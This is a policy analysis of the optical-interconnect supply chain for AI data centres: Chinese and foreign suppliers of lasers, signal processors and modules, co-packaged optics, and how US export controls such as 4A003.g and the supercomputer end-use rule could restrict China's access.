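The leading makers of fast indium phosphide lasers are outside China. Cignal AI's *800GbE Optics Shipments to Grow 60% in 2025* (2025) names Coherent, Broadcom and Lumentum, all American, as key sources of critical optical components. Chinese module makers buy EMLs and continuous-wave lasers from Lumentum, Coherent and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric, according to Counterpoint Research. Kwon's *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외* (2026) reports that Chinese firms still make few of the high-end optical parts they need.

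Lasers are also scarce. A Chinese laser-chip maker's draft listing document for the Hong Kong stock exchange describes a general shortage that is worst for the chips in fast modules, which only a limited number of manufacturers can supply reliably. Cignal AI agrees that supply is short but notes that laser makers are already adding capacity.

The same laser-chip maker is a partial exception to foreign dominance. In the company profile it filed with HKEX, it ranks itself sixth in the world and reports capacity for 10 million continuous-wave lasers, which it says is among the largest anywhere. If an 800 Gb/s silicon photonics module uses four of these lasers, that capacity is enough for 2.5 million modules. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs up to about 350,000 modules, at 3.5 per accelerator, so on paper the company could supply the lasers for about seven such clusters.

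Continuous-wave lasers look like a weak place to apply a control, even though companies may exaggerate in listing documents to attract investors and not every laser from such a factory will be good enough for the fastest modules. EMLs are a better place because they are harder to make, but silicon photonics does not need them and grows much faster in the forecast above.

### Silicon photonics chips

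A silicon photonics chip replaces the separate modulators and many of the small passive parts in a conventional module. Module makers and specialist firms design these chips, and contract factories produce them. Tower Semiconductor in Israel, GlobalFoundries in the United States and TSMC in Taiwan offer this service.

The features on such a chip are much larger than those on an AI accelerator, so the factory doesn't need the most advanced lithography machines. China has many factories of this class. If foreign factories refused Chinese orders, module makers would lose time moving their designs to a new production line, but they could probably still make the chips.

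### Signal processors

Counterpoint Research describes Broadcom and Marvell, both American, as a duopoly in high-speed signal processors. Innolight and Eoptolink, the two largest Chinese module makers, depend on them for these chips. Broadcom and Marvell design the chips, but they are manufactured by TSMC, which also makes Nvidia's accelerators.

Newcomers have had trouble catching up. Cignal AI reported that MaxLinear, a third American supplier, has raised its sales forecast for signal processors but delayed production of those for 1,600 Gb/s modules. Existing suppliers can expand faster if TSMC has manufacturing capacity to sell them.

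Signal processors resemble AI chips more than any other layer does. A US rule would reach both designers directly, and Chinese chip factories struggle to match the processes TSMC uses for the newest versions. The main weakness is that some modules work without a signal processor, although they require more from the chips at each end of the link.

### Isolators and other passive parts

Passive parts guide light without using power. They include connectors, isolators, and the small blocks that line up fibres with a chip. An isolator lets light through in only one direction, which keeps reflections from disturbing the laser. Isolators usually contain a magnetic crystal made with rare-earth elements.

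High-end lasers come largely from outside China, but packaging, substrates and passive parts do not, according to Cignal AI. Cignal AI also warned about China's rare-earth controls, naming isolators in particular. TFC is one of the main Chinese suppliers. It gets about 75% of its revenue from customers outside China, according to Laser Focus World's *Can the U.S. and China really ‘wall off’ AI?*. Lightwave's *Innolight named as the #1 optical transceiver supplier of 2023* (2024) lists TFC among Nvidia's suppliers.

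According to the optical-component maker's listing document, components make up over 45% of a module's cost. That figure includes lasers and other active parts, and the company has an interest in reporting a high one. It is unclear how quickly other countries could replace China's production of passive parts. This hardly matters for a control aimed at China, since the United States and its allies cannot withhold parts that China mostly makes for itself.

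### Assembly and test

The module maker has to align lasers, chips and fibres precisely, fix them in place, remove the heat and test every finished unit at full speed. Small errors ruin modules, so much of a manufacturer's advantage comes from getting a high proportion to pass. Counterpoint Research compares Innolight's role to Foxconn's in consumer electronics and says Innolight's lead rests on more than cheap labour.

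Innolight has been the largest module maker since 2023, according to a ranking by the research firm LightCounting, reported by Lightwave. Cignal AI estimates that Innolight sold $2.6 billion of data-centre optics in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of Eoptolink at $1.1 billion. The American company Applied Optoelectronics sold $81 million. The estimate for Innolight is consistent with the company's own accounts. Yicai Global's *China’s Innolight Seeks USD8 Billion in Hong Kong’s Largest Listing* gives its total revenue for the quarter as $2.9 billion, which presumably includes some products for other markets.

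Coherent is the largest Western module maker, and some of its factories are in China. Lumentum left the module business and later returned by buying Cloud Light. Nvidia also sells modules and relies heavily on Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer whose main plants are in Thailand. Innolight and other Chinese companies have also been building factories in Thailand and Indonesia, partly to protect their American sales from tariffs.

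Cignal AI considers assembly and test the hardest part of the chain to expand. Fabrinet is already short of supplies and would need years to replace Innolight, Eoptolink and HG Genuine, another Chinese maker. Counterpoint Research thinks Western module makers could not take over the two leaders' volume within 12 to 24 months. More than 42 million modules of 400 Gb/s or faster shipped in 2025, according to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026). Chinese makers' export orders stretch into 2028, according to The Star's *Economic Watch* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua.

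### How large the Chinese share is

Several figures for the Chinese share have circulated since Reuters reported the draft US import ban in August 2026. They conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had announced no such ban by September, according to Arnold & Porter's *FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026), and Kwon reported that the equipment rules the agency finalised around then left out transceivers.

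| Origin of the figure | Chinese companies | Innolight alone | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cignal AI | About 60% | 34% | Revenue from data-centre optics; Innolight's share is for the first quarter of 2026 |
| Counterpoint Research | About 60% | 27% | Revenue from data-centre modules in 2025 |
| Counterpoint Research | Nearly two-thirds | – | Number of modules in 2025 |
| TrendForce | 56% | – | Contract manufacturing capacity, forecast for 2026 |

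Reuters also gave 27% for Innolight, but this is not a separate estimate. The fuller text of its story, in Aaj News' *Trump administration plans ban on Chinese AI data center devices* (2026), attributes the number to Counterpoint Research.

The 27% and 34% figures differ mostly because they cover different periods. Cignal AI's figures for 2025 also put Innolight at just over a quarter of the market, with more than $5 billion out of more than $19 billion. Innolight's share rose from 25% in the first quarter of 2025 to 34% a year later, while the market doubled. Counterpoint Research ranks Coherent second for 2025, with 17%, while Cignal AI ranks Eoptolink second.

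Chinese makers sell two-thirds of the units but earn only 60% of the revenue, which implies that their average module sells for about a quarter less than the average module from elsewhere. They may charge less for the same product or sell more of the slower kinds, but we can't tell which from these totals.

The 56% is an estimate of Chinese companies' share of the world's future production capacity, which can differ from their share of sales. It comes from the market research firm TrendForce, whose analysis I-Connect007 published. *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) gives it as a share of the global market. TrendForce attributes 46 percentage points of world capacity to Innolight, Eoptolink and other exporters that serve North America, which leaves about 10 points for Chinese companies with other customers.

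All of these shares depend on the size of the total market, which is uncertain. Frost & Sullivan put the 2025 data-centre optics market at $16.2 billion, while CIC, the consultancy behind the laser-chip maker's document, put it at $23.1 billion. Sales of $5 billion would be 31% of the smaller total and 22% of the larger.

Most of the figures also count companies by nationality, so they count a module that Innolight assembles in Thailand as Chinese, but not one that Coherent assembles in China. A US rule on parts would have to cover Chinese companies' operations in Southeast Asia. China's government has the most control over what is made in China, but the published shares do not show how much that is.

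Innolight's share is higher still in faster modules, at over 40% of the 800 Gb/s market according to Xinhua, although Cignal AI's *Optical Component Revenue Reaches Nearly $25B in 2025* (2026) found Eoptolink, Coherent and Nvidia closing the gap. Below the leaders, shares fall quickly. A specialised module maker that ranked fifth worldwide in 2024 had 2.9% of revenue, according to its HKEX listing document. Another Chinese company, also applying to HKEX, ranked eleventh in 2025 with 0.8%, and seven of the ten companies above it were Chinese (the Foundation for American Innovation counts eight). Sanctions on Innolight and Eoptolink would therefore leave China with several smaller makers that could serve its own clusters.

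### Concentration compared with lithography and AI chips

The chip controls apply to unusually concentrated markets. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Nvidia said it had 95% of China's AI chip market in 2022, according to Reuters.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share. It is 10,000 for a single supplier and 1,000 for ten equal suppliers.

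| Product | Largest suppliers | Index | Where production takes place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | Netherlands |
| AI chips sold in China, 2022 | Nvidia, 95% | About 9,000 | Mainly Taiwan |
| Signal processors | Broadcom and Marvell | Around 5,000 or more | Mainly Taiwan |
| Indium phosphide wafers | Sumitomo 42%, AXT 36%, JX 13% | About 3,200 | Japan and China |
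| Optical modules, early 2026 | Innolight 34%, Eoptolink 14% | 1,400–2,000 | China and Southeast Asia |

The figure for signal processors assumes that Broadcom and Marvell share nearly the whole market. The figure for modules is a range because the smaller makers' sales could be divided among them in different ways. High-speed lasers are missing because there is no full set of market shares to calculate from. They have at least four large suppliers, so their figure would probably fall between those for wafers and modules.

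No part of an optical link has a supply as concentrated as that of lithography machines or AI chips when the controls began. Where suppliers produce matters as much as the concentration index. The wafer market is fairly concentrated, but one of the two leading suppliers produces in Beijing. Signal processors have few suppliers and no large producer in China.

A control on lasers would also need more governments to agree. The chip controls already depend on other governments to some extent. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* points out that American dominance in AI chips relies on single-source suppliers of advanced equipment and materials in Asia and Europe. Because each of those suppliers has no competitor, only its own government has to agree to restrict its product. With lasers, American companies would lose sales to Mitsubishi Electric unless Japan adopted the control too.

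### What the United States and its allies could deny to China

Signal processors are the only layer that the United States could probably deny to China largely on its own. With Japan's help, it could also restrict the fastest EMLs. The problem with both controls is that Chinese companies put most of these parts into modules for foreign customers.

About 61% of Innolight's revenue comes from the United States, according to Laser Focus World. Eoptolink earned 78% of its 2024 revenue outside China, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. If Broadcom, Marvell and the laser makers stopped supplying these two companies, American data centres would run short of modules long before other suppliers could replace the two companies' output. Any workable rule would have to allow parts for modules that will be exported and block parts for modules that will go into Chinese clusters.

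That distinction would be hard to enforce within a single company. Innolight supplies Huawei and Alibaba as well as Google and Nvidia, according to The Wire China's *Company in the News Zhongji Innolight* (2026). If its share of units matches its share of revenue, it made roughly 11 million of the fast modules that shipped in 2025. Diverting about 3% of them would be enough to equip a cluster of 100,000 accelerators.

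Such a buyer could also afford to pay well above the market price. Dividing Cignal AI's $19 billion by its 42 million modules gives an average price of about $450. At that price, 350,000 modules cost less than $160 million, while 100,000 advanced accelerators cost billions of dollars.

The foreign lead is also greatest in the parts that Chinese clusters currently need least. Counterpoint Research reports that Chinese cloud companies mostly build clusters with 100 and 400 Gb/s links, because chip controls deny them the most powerful accelerators. A 400 Gb/s module can run eight channels at 50 Gb/s each, a speed that the laser-chip maker's document lists as ordinary for simpler lasers. If China obtained faster accelerators, whose ports work best with 800 or 1,600 Gb/s modules, a control on signal processors and EMLs could hold back its clusters until Chinese suppliers caught up.

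The small number of signal-processor suppliers could also help inspectors verify an agreement between states. To estimate how many fast modules exist, inspectors could audit the sales of two or three chip designers, which would be easier than auditing the output of dozens of assembly plants. They would still miss modules that work without a signal processor and modules that use chips from an undeclared factory.

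## What co-packaged optics would change

Co-packaged optics converts the signal to light beside the switch chip, so a network needs far fewer of the plug-in modules that Chinese companies assemble. Only a few companies, mostly Taiwanese and American, can make the packages in quantity. That could give the United States and its allies a better place to apply a control, though it might duplicate the controls they already have on chips.

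### Optical engines and outside lasers

The optical engine, which replaces the module, combines a photonic chip that holds the modulators and photodiodes with an electronic chip that holds the drivers and amplifiers. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, count 72 engines in Nvidia's first co-packaged switch, which has 144 ports of 800 Gb/s. The electrical signal travels a few centimetres at most.

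Designers normally put the lasers outside the package, in a plug-in module that a technician can swap, and a fibre carries the steady beam to the engines. They do this because lasers fail more often than the other parts and tolerate heat poorly, and the switch chip is the hottest part in the box. In Nvidia's switch, each laser module serves eight ports, according to Lockwood's *Spectrum-X Photonics*. The beam loses power at every connection, so each laser has to emit about 280 milliwatts, which makes it run hotter and wear out sooner.

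Near-packaged optics is a compromise between this design and the plug-in module. The engine sits close to the chip but on its own substrate, and a short copper path connects the two. A technician can detach the engine in most versions, but the industry uses the term loosely, and Lightmatter solders its near-packaged engine to the main board.

### Power and reliability

Meta measured 5.4 watts per 800 Gb/s for the optical engine and laser together in Broadcom's switches, compared with about 15 watts for a plug-in module. For Nvidia's switch, Patel and colleagues estimate 4 to 5 watts, compared with 16 to 17 for a plug-in module. Nvidia's own figures of 9 and 30 watts are consistent with both sets of figures if they refer to 1,600 Gb/s interfaces rather than 800 Gb/s.

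These savings are large for each link but make up a small share of the cluster's total power and cost. Patel and colleagues calculate that the whole network uses 9% of the power in a cluster with three layers of switches. Co-packaged switches would cut the cluster's total power by 2% and its total cost by 3%. If the operator also uses their higher port counts to remove a layer of switches, the savings rise to 4% of power and up to 7% of cost.

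Reliability may matter more to buyers. Meta ran 15 switches for about 11 months and found an average of 2.6 million hours between failures for each 400 Gb/s port, compared with 550,000 hours for similar plug-in modules. In a cluster with a million such ports, this difference would cut failures from about 44 a day to about nine. By March 2026 Meta had passed 50 million device-hours on newer systems, and Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026) reports that the early results still favoured co-packaged optics.

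When co-packaged optics do fail, the consequences can be worse. If a plug-in module fails, traffic goes around one link while someone replaces the module. In the switches Meta tested, an irreparable fault could disable all 64 of a switch's 800 Gb/s ports. In an earlier talk covered by Converge Digest, Meta's Drew Alduino asked, "If a CPO port fails, do I lose a switch node?" A former AI architect told the research firm Third Bridge that many companies are choosing near-packaged optics first, partly because of the cost of replacing whole switches.

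### What ships in late 2026

Co-packaged optics has reached customers, but only in scale-out switches and apparently in modest numbers.

| Product | Position of the optics | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom Bailly | Scale-out switch | Limited shipments |
| Nvidia Quantum-X Photonics | Scale-out switch (InfiniBand) | In use at the cloud company Lambda since June 2026 |
| Nvidia Spectrum-X Photonics | Scale-out switch (Ethernet) | In production, shipping to selected partners |
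| Nvidia NVLink 6 switch, optical version | Scale-up switch linking racks | Planned for the Vera Rubin generation |
| Nvidia Feynman | GPU package | Planned for 2028 |

StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers* names the company at each stage of Nvidia's supply chain. TSMC makes the photonic chips, and SPIL, also of Taiwan, packages and tests them. Lumentum makes the laser chips, TFC of China assembles the laser modules, and Foxconn builds the switch. "Full production" seems to describe the state of the assembly line more than how much it produces. Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production* cites TrendForce's finding that Nvidia had begun shipping to selected partners while Broadcom continued limited shipments.

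Optical engines are one bottleneck because few suppliers can make them in volume. Packaging is another because AI chips compete for the same capacity, according to 许 in *TrendForce：英伟达、博通CPO交换机展开小量出货*. *NPO, Riding the Wind* (Li, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis now expects large-scale deployment only in 2028 or 2029. It also reports that Morgan Stanley forecasts shipments of 6 to 7 million engines in 2027, compared with the 20 to 30 million the market had expected. At 1,600 to 3,200 Gb/s each, that many engines could carry as much traffic as 12 to 28 million 800 Gb/s modules. Module makers shipped more than 42 million fast modules in 2025 and have grown quickly since, so plug-in modules would probably still carry most of the traffic in 2027.

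### When optics enters scale-up networks

Scale-up networks are the larger potential use for co-packaged optics, because each accelerator sends about nine times as much data over them as over the scale-out network. Nvidia is keeping copper inside the rack for Vera Rubin, the generation that began shipping this autumn. It plans to connect eight racks into a pod of 576 GPUs using a co-packaged optics switch for NVLink, its scale-up network. In the Feynman generation, the optics move onto the GPU's package, and Counterpoint Research expects the first versions to keep their lasers separate (*From Blackwell to Feynman*, 2026).

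By then, copper will be hard to sustain. Chen puts scale-up bandwidth per rack at about 130,000 GB/s for Blackwell and more than 1 million GB/s for Feynman (*Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave*, 2026). Alduino expects scale-up networks of more than 256 accelerators to need optics. Patel and colleagues believe Amazon's Trainium 4 accelerator will also use optical links, supplied by Celestial AI, a start-up that Marvell agreed to buy.

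The dates could easily slip. Feynman would need a great many optical connections, and Patel and colleagues doubted that suppliers could deliver tens of millions of them by late 2027.

Nvidia has meanwhile been securing its supply of lasers. On 2 March, it announced a $2 billion investment in Lumentum (NVIDIA, 2026), and in a second announcement it promised the same sum to Coherent. Each deal also includes a multibillion-dollar purchase commitment and rights to future laser capacity, and supports new US manufacturing. Both companies make laser components for co-packaged systems (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia invests $4B in co-packaged optics suppliers Lumentum, Coherent*, 2026).

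Neither agreement is exclusive, so Lumentum and Coherent can still sell to Chinese module makers. In a shortage, though, Nvidia's capacity rights would give it priority over those buyers. Nvidia's purchase commitments would also reduce both companies' losses if the US government later stopped them from selling lasers to China.

### How integration could help a control

Co-packaged optics would end buyers' ability to choose a plug-in module independently of the switch. Owen (2026) observes in *Optics Without Lock-In* that the same vendor usually makes and integrates the switch chip and the optics. A buyer that once had dozens of module suppliers would depend on Nvidia, Broadcom or another switch designer.

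Those designers depend in turn on TSMC, whose COUPE process bonds the electronic chip directly onto the photonic chip. Doing this without the usual solder bumps shortens the connection and allows faster signals. TSMC makes the electronic chip on a 7-nanometre process and the photonic chip on a 65-nanometre process, neither of which is especially advanced, so the scarce skill is the bonding. Patel and colleagues say TSMC is the only contract chipmaker to have demonstrated this kind of bonding at reasonable scale, and that Intel has struggled to match it. TSMC also declines to package photonic chips from other factories. Broadcom, whose current switch uses a different method limited to 100 Gb/s per lane, is also moving to COUPE.

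Supply at this stage is therefore far more concentrated than in module assembly, and restricting it would require the cooperation of one company and its government.

Integration would also make the equipment easier to count. Nvidia's largest co-packaged switch has 512 ports of 800 Gb/s, and a two-layer network of 768 such switches can connect 131,072 accelerators. With plug-in optics, the switches alone would hold almost 200,000 twin-port modules. An exporter could report the location of 768 large liquid-cooled machines, and inspectors enforcing an international agreement could visit them. They would still have to account for about 131,000 modules in the servers' network cards, which use plug-in optics for now.

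### Ways around the package

The weakness of a US control on China is that Chinese buyers may not want the part that is easiest to deny them. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, reports that Tencent and Alibaba Cloud are prioritizing near-packaged optics. A socketed engine can come from a different company than the switch chip, and its maker does not have to fit it inside the chip's package. Chinese suppliers could start with slower engines that avoid TSMC's bonding method, as Broadcom did. James (2026) reports in *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground as the industry hedges* that analysts expect near-packaged products to sell in volume until the end of the decade.

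China would also keep a role in the supply chain because the laser sits outside the package. TFC already builds laser modules for Nvidia, and Cignal AI says such modules for co-packaged and near-packaged optics are assembled in China. The same factories could supply Chinese switches if they had the laser chips. Those chips may be a better target for a US control than the continuous-wave lasers in ordinary modules, because they have to be more powerful. But a designer could instead use more lasers of lower power, each feeding fewer channels, though the system would be bulkier. China could also withhold laser modules from Nvidia, and a US import ban might cover them.

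Plug-in modules also remain available, and suppliers are still improving them. Arista's new XPO format, which Microsoft supports, should reach mass production in 2027, and DIGITIMES suggests it could delay the adoption of co-packaged optics. In a scale-out network, a Chinese developer without co-packaged switches would forgo the saving of 2 to 4% of cluster power calculated above, a similar percentage saving in cost, and some reliability. These losses are too small to make a developer cancel a training run.

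Using pluggable modules instead of co-packaged optics would add more power in scale-up networks. Each Blackwell GPU can send 7,200 Gb/s over its scale-up links, which would require nine 800 Gb/s modules at the GPU and nine at the switch. These 18 modules would draw about 300 watts, compared with about 80 for co-packaged optics. The extra 220 watts is a tenth of the roughly 2,200 watts per GPU that Patel and colleagues count for a whole cluster. At their price of $1,000 for a 1,600 Gb/s module, the same capacity would cost about $9,000 per GPU.

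Patel and colleagues consider plug-in optics too expensive for this job, which is true for a company that can buy something better. Huawei's CloudMatrix design uses them anyway. But the penalty would grow with bandwidth. At twice the speed, the same modules would waste power equal to about a fifth of what the cluster now uses.

A control on signal processors is the most promising one for plug-in modules, but co-packaged optics could weaken it because co-packaged links do not need these processors. The modules planned for Vera Rubin's network cards also omit them, relying on processing in the chips at either end. If Chinese designers do the same, a ban on signal processor sales by Broadcom and Marvell would matter less, although the switch and network chips would have to do more of the processing.

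### What a control would add to chip controls

Once the optics are inside a product, a rule on the product covers them. Nobody can buy the optical engines in an Nvidia switch without buying the switch, and from 2028 the same should be true of the engines in a Feynman GPU. A separate American control on those engines would add little besides paperwork. It would not stop smugglers either, since a smuggled GPU would already contain its optics.

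A separate control on co-packaged optics would have some effect on equipment that China designs itself. The United States and Taiwan could stop TSMC from making optical engines for Chinese switches and accelerators, and the United States could restrict the high-power laser chips. The obvious target would be Huawei, which relies on optics more than Nvidia does. On present figures, the control would make Huawei's clusters use perhaps a tenth more power but would not make them smaller. The effect could become serious around 2028 if accelerators need to send more data than plug-in modules can carry and Chinese companies have not built good optical engines of their own.

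Until then, a government that wants to limit the size of clusters through their networks would do better to focus on the switch chip, because a large cluster needs switches whether its optics are plug-in, near-packaged or co-packaged.

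## What export law already covers and how a new control could be drawn

US export law has an entry for fast links between computers, but sellers of optical modules classify them as ordinary telecommunications equipment, which most Chinese buyers can import without a licence. Separate rules restrict sales for use in supercomputers and sales to named companies. A new control could tighten any of these rules or add an entry for optics.

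### An old entry for fast links

The Commerce Control List is the US catalogue of goods, software and know-how that may need an export licence. The first digit of each entry gives its category, such as 4 for computers or 5 for telecommunications and information security. Entry 4A003.g covers equipment "specially designed" to combine the performance of several computers through external links that each carry more than 2.0 GB/s in one direction. The entry appears in a *Commerce Control List* archived in 2013 and was still in eCFR's continuously updated *The Commerce Control List* in August 2026.

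The entry comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states agree on common lists of goods with military uses. The EU and Britain base their lists on Wassenaar's and have included the same entry, so many US allies have a legal starting point for a control on links.

The United States controls 4A003.g equipment for national security reasons, and exporters need a licence to send it to China. An exception called GBS lets them send it to many friendlier countries without one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) notes in its replies to public comments on the chip controls that GBS does not apply to China.

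The speed limit of 2.0 GB/s, or 16 Gb/s, is very low by current standards. An 800 Gb/s module carries 100 GB/s, which is 50 times the limit. Even if each lane counts as a separate link, a 100 Gb/s lane carries 12.5 GB/s and still exceeds it. So does a 25 Gb/s port on an ordinary server. If speed were the only test, exporters would need licences to send China most modern network equipment.

The "specially designed" test narrows the entry considerably. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Definitions of Terms*, an item meets the test if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function the entry describes, or if it is a part or accessory for a listed item. BIS gives the example of a garage door opener, which sends a coded signal to another device but is not specially designed to set off explosives.

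BIS still releases some parts and accessories that meet the test. It releases a part if, for example, an equivalent is already in production for goods that are unlisted or only lightly controlled, or if documents from the time of development show that the maker developed the part as a general-purpose product. A standard plug-in module should qualify because it works in a telephone company's router as well as in an AI cluster. The releases do not cover complete switches, and an optical engine developed only to join accelerators might not meet their conditions.

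The entry also excludes backplanes and other internal connections, passive equipment, "network access controllers" and "communication channel controllers". Bare fibre is passive, and the two kinds of controller correspond roughly to network cards. Transceivers fit these exclusions less well because they contain active electronics and convert signals without controlling where the data goes. Their makers probably have to rely on the "specially designed" test instead.

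### How sellers classify real products

Sellers must also check local network equipment against the telecommunications category, and they place their modules there. F5's *Export Product Classification Guide* puts optics and small plug-in modules under 5A991, a catch-all entry for ordinary telecommunications equipment. Trellix's *Product Matrix by SKU* lists a network kit with two 100 Gb/s ports under the same entry. Those ports run at six times the 4A003.g limit, so Trellix evidently does not think speed alone brings a product under 4A003.g. Makers of 400 and 800 Gb/s modules could reason the same way. But US companies normally classify their own products, and BIS can overrule them.

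Switches usually contain encryption, which puts them under 5A002 or 5A992. Cisco's *ECCN Country Matrix* includes both, along with 5A991 and 4A994. Paragraph 4A994.j covers links between computers, with a limit of only 80 MB/s.

The United States controls equipment classified under 5A991 or 4A994 only for anti-terrorism reasons, which do not trigger a licence requirement for China. A seller's choice between the two classifications therefore makes no difference in an ordinary sale to a Chinese buyer.

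4A003.g may fit scale-up switches better than it fits transceivers. A note to the computer category says that units directly joining the buses or channels of processors or their main memory are not telecommunications equipment. A switch inside one rack might still be excluded as an internal connection. That exclusion would be harder to apply to Nvidia's planned optical switch for joining eight racks, although the switch's classification would depend on how BIS defines the boundary of a single computer.

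### The supercomputer rule

An end-use rule requires a licence because of what the buyer plans to do, even if the goods normally need none. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced one for supercomputers. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical speed of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the space is enough for 400 large racks side by side.

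The number of accelerators this takes depends on the model. The table uses Nvidia's published peak speeds and applies whichever limit a cluster reaches first.

| Nvidia accelerator | 64-bit speed (teraflops) | 32-bit speed (teraflops) | Accelerators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 19.5 | 19.5 | About 5,100 |
| H100 or H200 | 67 | 67 | About 1,500 |
| H20 (made for China) | 1 | 44 | About 4,500 |
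| GB200, per GPU | 40 | 80 | 2,500 |

The 64-bit speeds for the A100 and H100 include tensor cores, the parts of the chip that specialise in matrix multiplication. Without them, the H100 figure would be about 2,900.

These are small clusters by frontier standards, but the definition is based on 64-bit and 32-bit speed, which matters little for AI training. Scientific simulations use 64-bit numbers, while developers train AI models mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. A designer can cut a chip's 64-bit and 32-bit speed with little harm to training, so that a cluster can hold more chips and stay below the limit.

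The limit on space leaves another gap. Suppose the 16,384 accelerators in the worked example are H100s, spread evenly over one storey of about 6,600 square metres, a little less than a football pitch. If BIS counts the aisles as part of the space, each block of 41,600 cubic feet would hold just under 100 petaflops. Optical links would still connect all the accelerators at full speed.

### Which network parts the supercomputer rule reaches

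The rule is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. It applies when an exporter knows that an item will go into a supercomputer in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, or will help build, run or repair such a supercomputer.

The rule applies only to certain entries, including 5A002 and 5A992, which cover most switches, and 4A003 and 4A994, which cover equipment for linking computers. It does not apply to 5A991, so a Chinese supercomputer operator needs a licensed supplier for an American switch but not for the 5A991 modules that plug into it. The same module would need a licence if its maker had classified it under 4A994. The rule also applies to signal processors classified as chips under 3A991, but not to those classified under 5A991.

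BIS can close this gap without rewriting the rule. It can notify individual companies that they need a licence to sell any item under US jurisdiction to a particular buyer because of the risk that the buyer will use it in a supercomputer. Letters to a handful of American laser and signal-processor companies would cover much of the supply.

No licence exception applies, and BIS reviews applications for China under a presumption of denial. However, it reviews them case by case if a foreign product not covered by the rule performs the same function. An American module maker could argue for such a review by citing the many Chinese modules on the market.

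The 2023 replies leave some doubt about whether the rule covers separate network equipment. BIS agreed that equipment for a supercomputer manufacturer's office network falls outside the rule if it plays no part in building or running a supercomputer. But BIS contradicts itself on stand-alone storage units, writing first that they are not components of a computer and then that it considers them components under one paragraph of the rule. A company selling stand-alone switches would have reason to ask for advice.

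Another commenter asked whether the type of interconnect affects the definition of a supercomputer. BIS answered that a typical supercomputer has thousands of cores working in parallel at one location, joined by a fast network such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. Computers connected over long distances through the internet do not meet the definition. A developer using low-communication training could put 1,400 H100s in each of eight cities, 11,200 in total, without having a supercomputer under US law.

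### Named buyers and foreign-made goods

Suppliers need a licence to send some or all goods under US jurisdiction to organisations on the Entity List. BIS added Huawei in 2019 and required a licence for all such goods, including modules under 5A991. A new control would therefore add little to the restrictions on American optics sold to Huawei.

Many parts of an optical link never pass through the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US law to goods made abroad if they are made with American technology, software or equipment and meet conditions about the product, destination or buyer. Broadcom's and Marvell's signal processors are clear candidates, since TSMC makes them in Taiwan from American designs and with American equipment. Whether the rule covers Mitsubishi Electric's lasers depends on the tools and software used in its factories.

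In 2022 BIS created new versions of this rule for advanced computing and supercomputers, and a stricter one for 28 companies marked with "footnote 4" on the Entity List. The stricter version applies if one of these companies is a party to the sale, or if the goods will go into parts or equipment that the company makes, buys or orders. If such a company ordered modules from Innolight, Broadcom would need a licence to supply signal processors that it knew were for that order.

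BIS interprets this version broadly. A commenter asked about an independent firm that buys a listed company's product and adds a foreign-made part, without the listed company's involvement. BIS replied that the added part still needs a licence. Foreign optical modules that a firm fits into a listed company's switches could likewise need a licence.

Foreign suppliers can respond to export controls by removing American technology from their products, as one commenter warned. BIS declined to narrow the rule but said it watches for this. Removing American technology would probably be easier for laser makers than for signal-processor makers, because the fastest signal processors depend on TSMC's factories and on largely American design software.

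### Four designs for a new control

The designs below are ways for the United States and its allies to restrict China.

| Design | Catches | Misses | Allies needed | Cost to telecoms and ordinary data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-rate threshold for modules | Fast modules exported to China | Modules made in China; slower modules | Countries with module factories, such as Thailand | High if the threshold is low enough to affect training |
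| Control on signal processors and lasers | Parts for fast modules, including those assembled in China | Chinese lasers; modules without signal processors | Japan for lasers; Taiwan to help enforce the rule on chips | Low for most telecoms; high for US data centres if licences are slow |
| End-use rule | Any covered part known to be for a large cluster | Sales through distributors; dispersed clusters | Japan and others that sell rival parts | Mostly the cost of checking customers |
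| List of buyers | All covered goods for named companies | Affiliates and new companies not on the list | The same countries as for an end-use rule | High for listed companies that also run clouds or make telecoms equipment |

### A data-rate threshold

BIS could require a licence for every module above a set speed, without applying the "specially designed" test. This rule would be simple for exporters to follow, but it would not stop Chinese module makers from supplying Chinese clusters, because those sales are not exports. The same kind of control would be far more powerful if China imposed it.

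The threshold would also be hard to set. If it applied to a module's total speed, a buyer could replace one 800 Gb/s module with two 400 Gb/s modules. If it applied to lanes of 100 Gb/s or more, it would miss 400 Gb/s modules with eight 50 Gb/s lanes, which suit most of the clusters that Chinese cloud companies build. In the worked example, even 100 Gb/s ports were fast enough to exchange gradients during the backward pass. A threshold below 100 Gb/s would cover equipment in ordinary corporate data centres and telephone networks.

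Any fixed number also needs regular revision. 4A003.g has become so outdated that enforcing its speed limit literally would disrupt ordinary trade.

### A control on signal processors and lasers

A control on parts would apply to the components that Chinese module makers still buy abroad. For signal processors and EMLs, BIS could set the limit at 100 Gb/s per lane. Broadband and mobile networks mostly use lasers at 10 or 25 Gb/s, so most telecoms equipment would remain unrestricted, apart from the newest long-distance links. Continuous-wave lasers would need a limit on power instead, because they have no data rate of their own.

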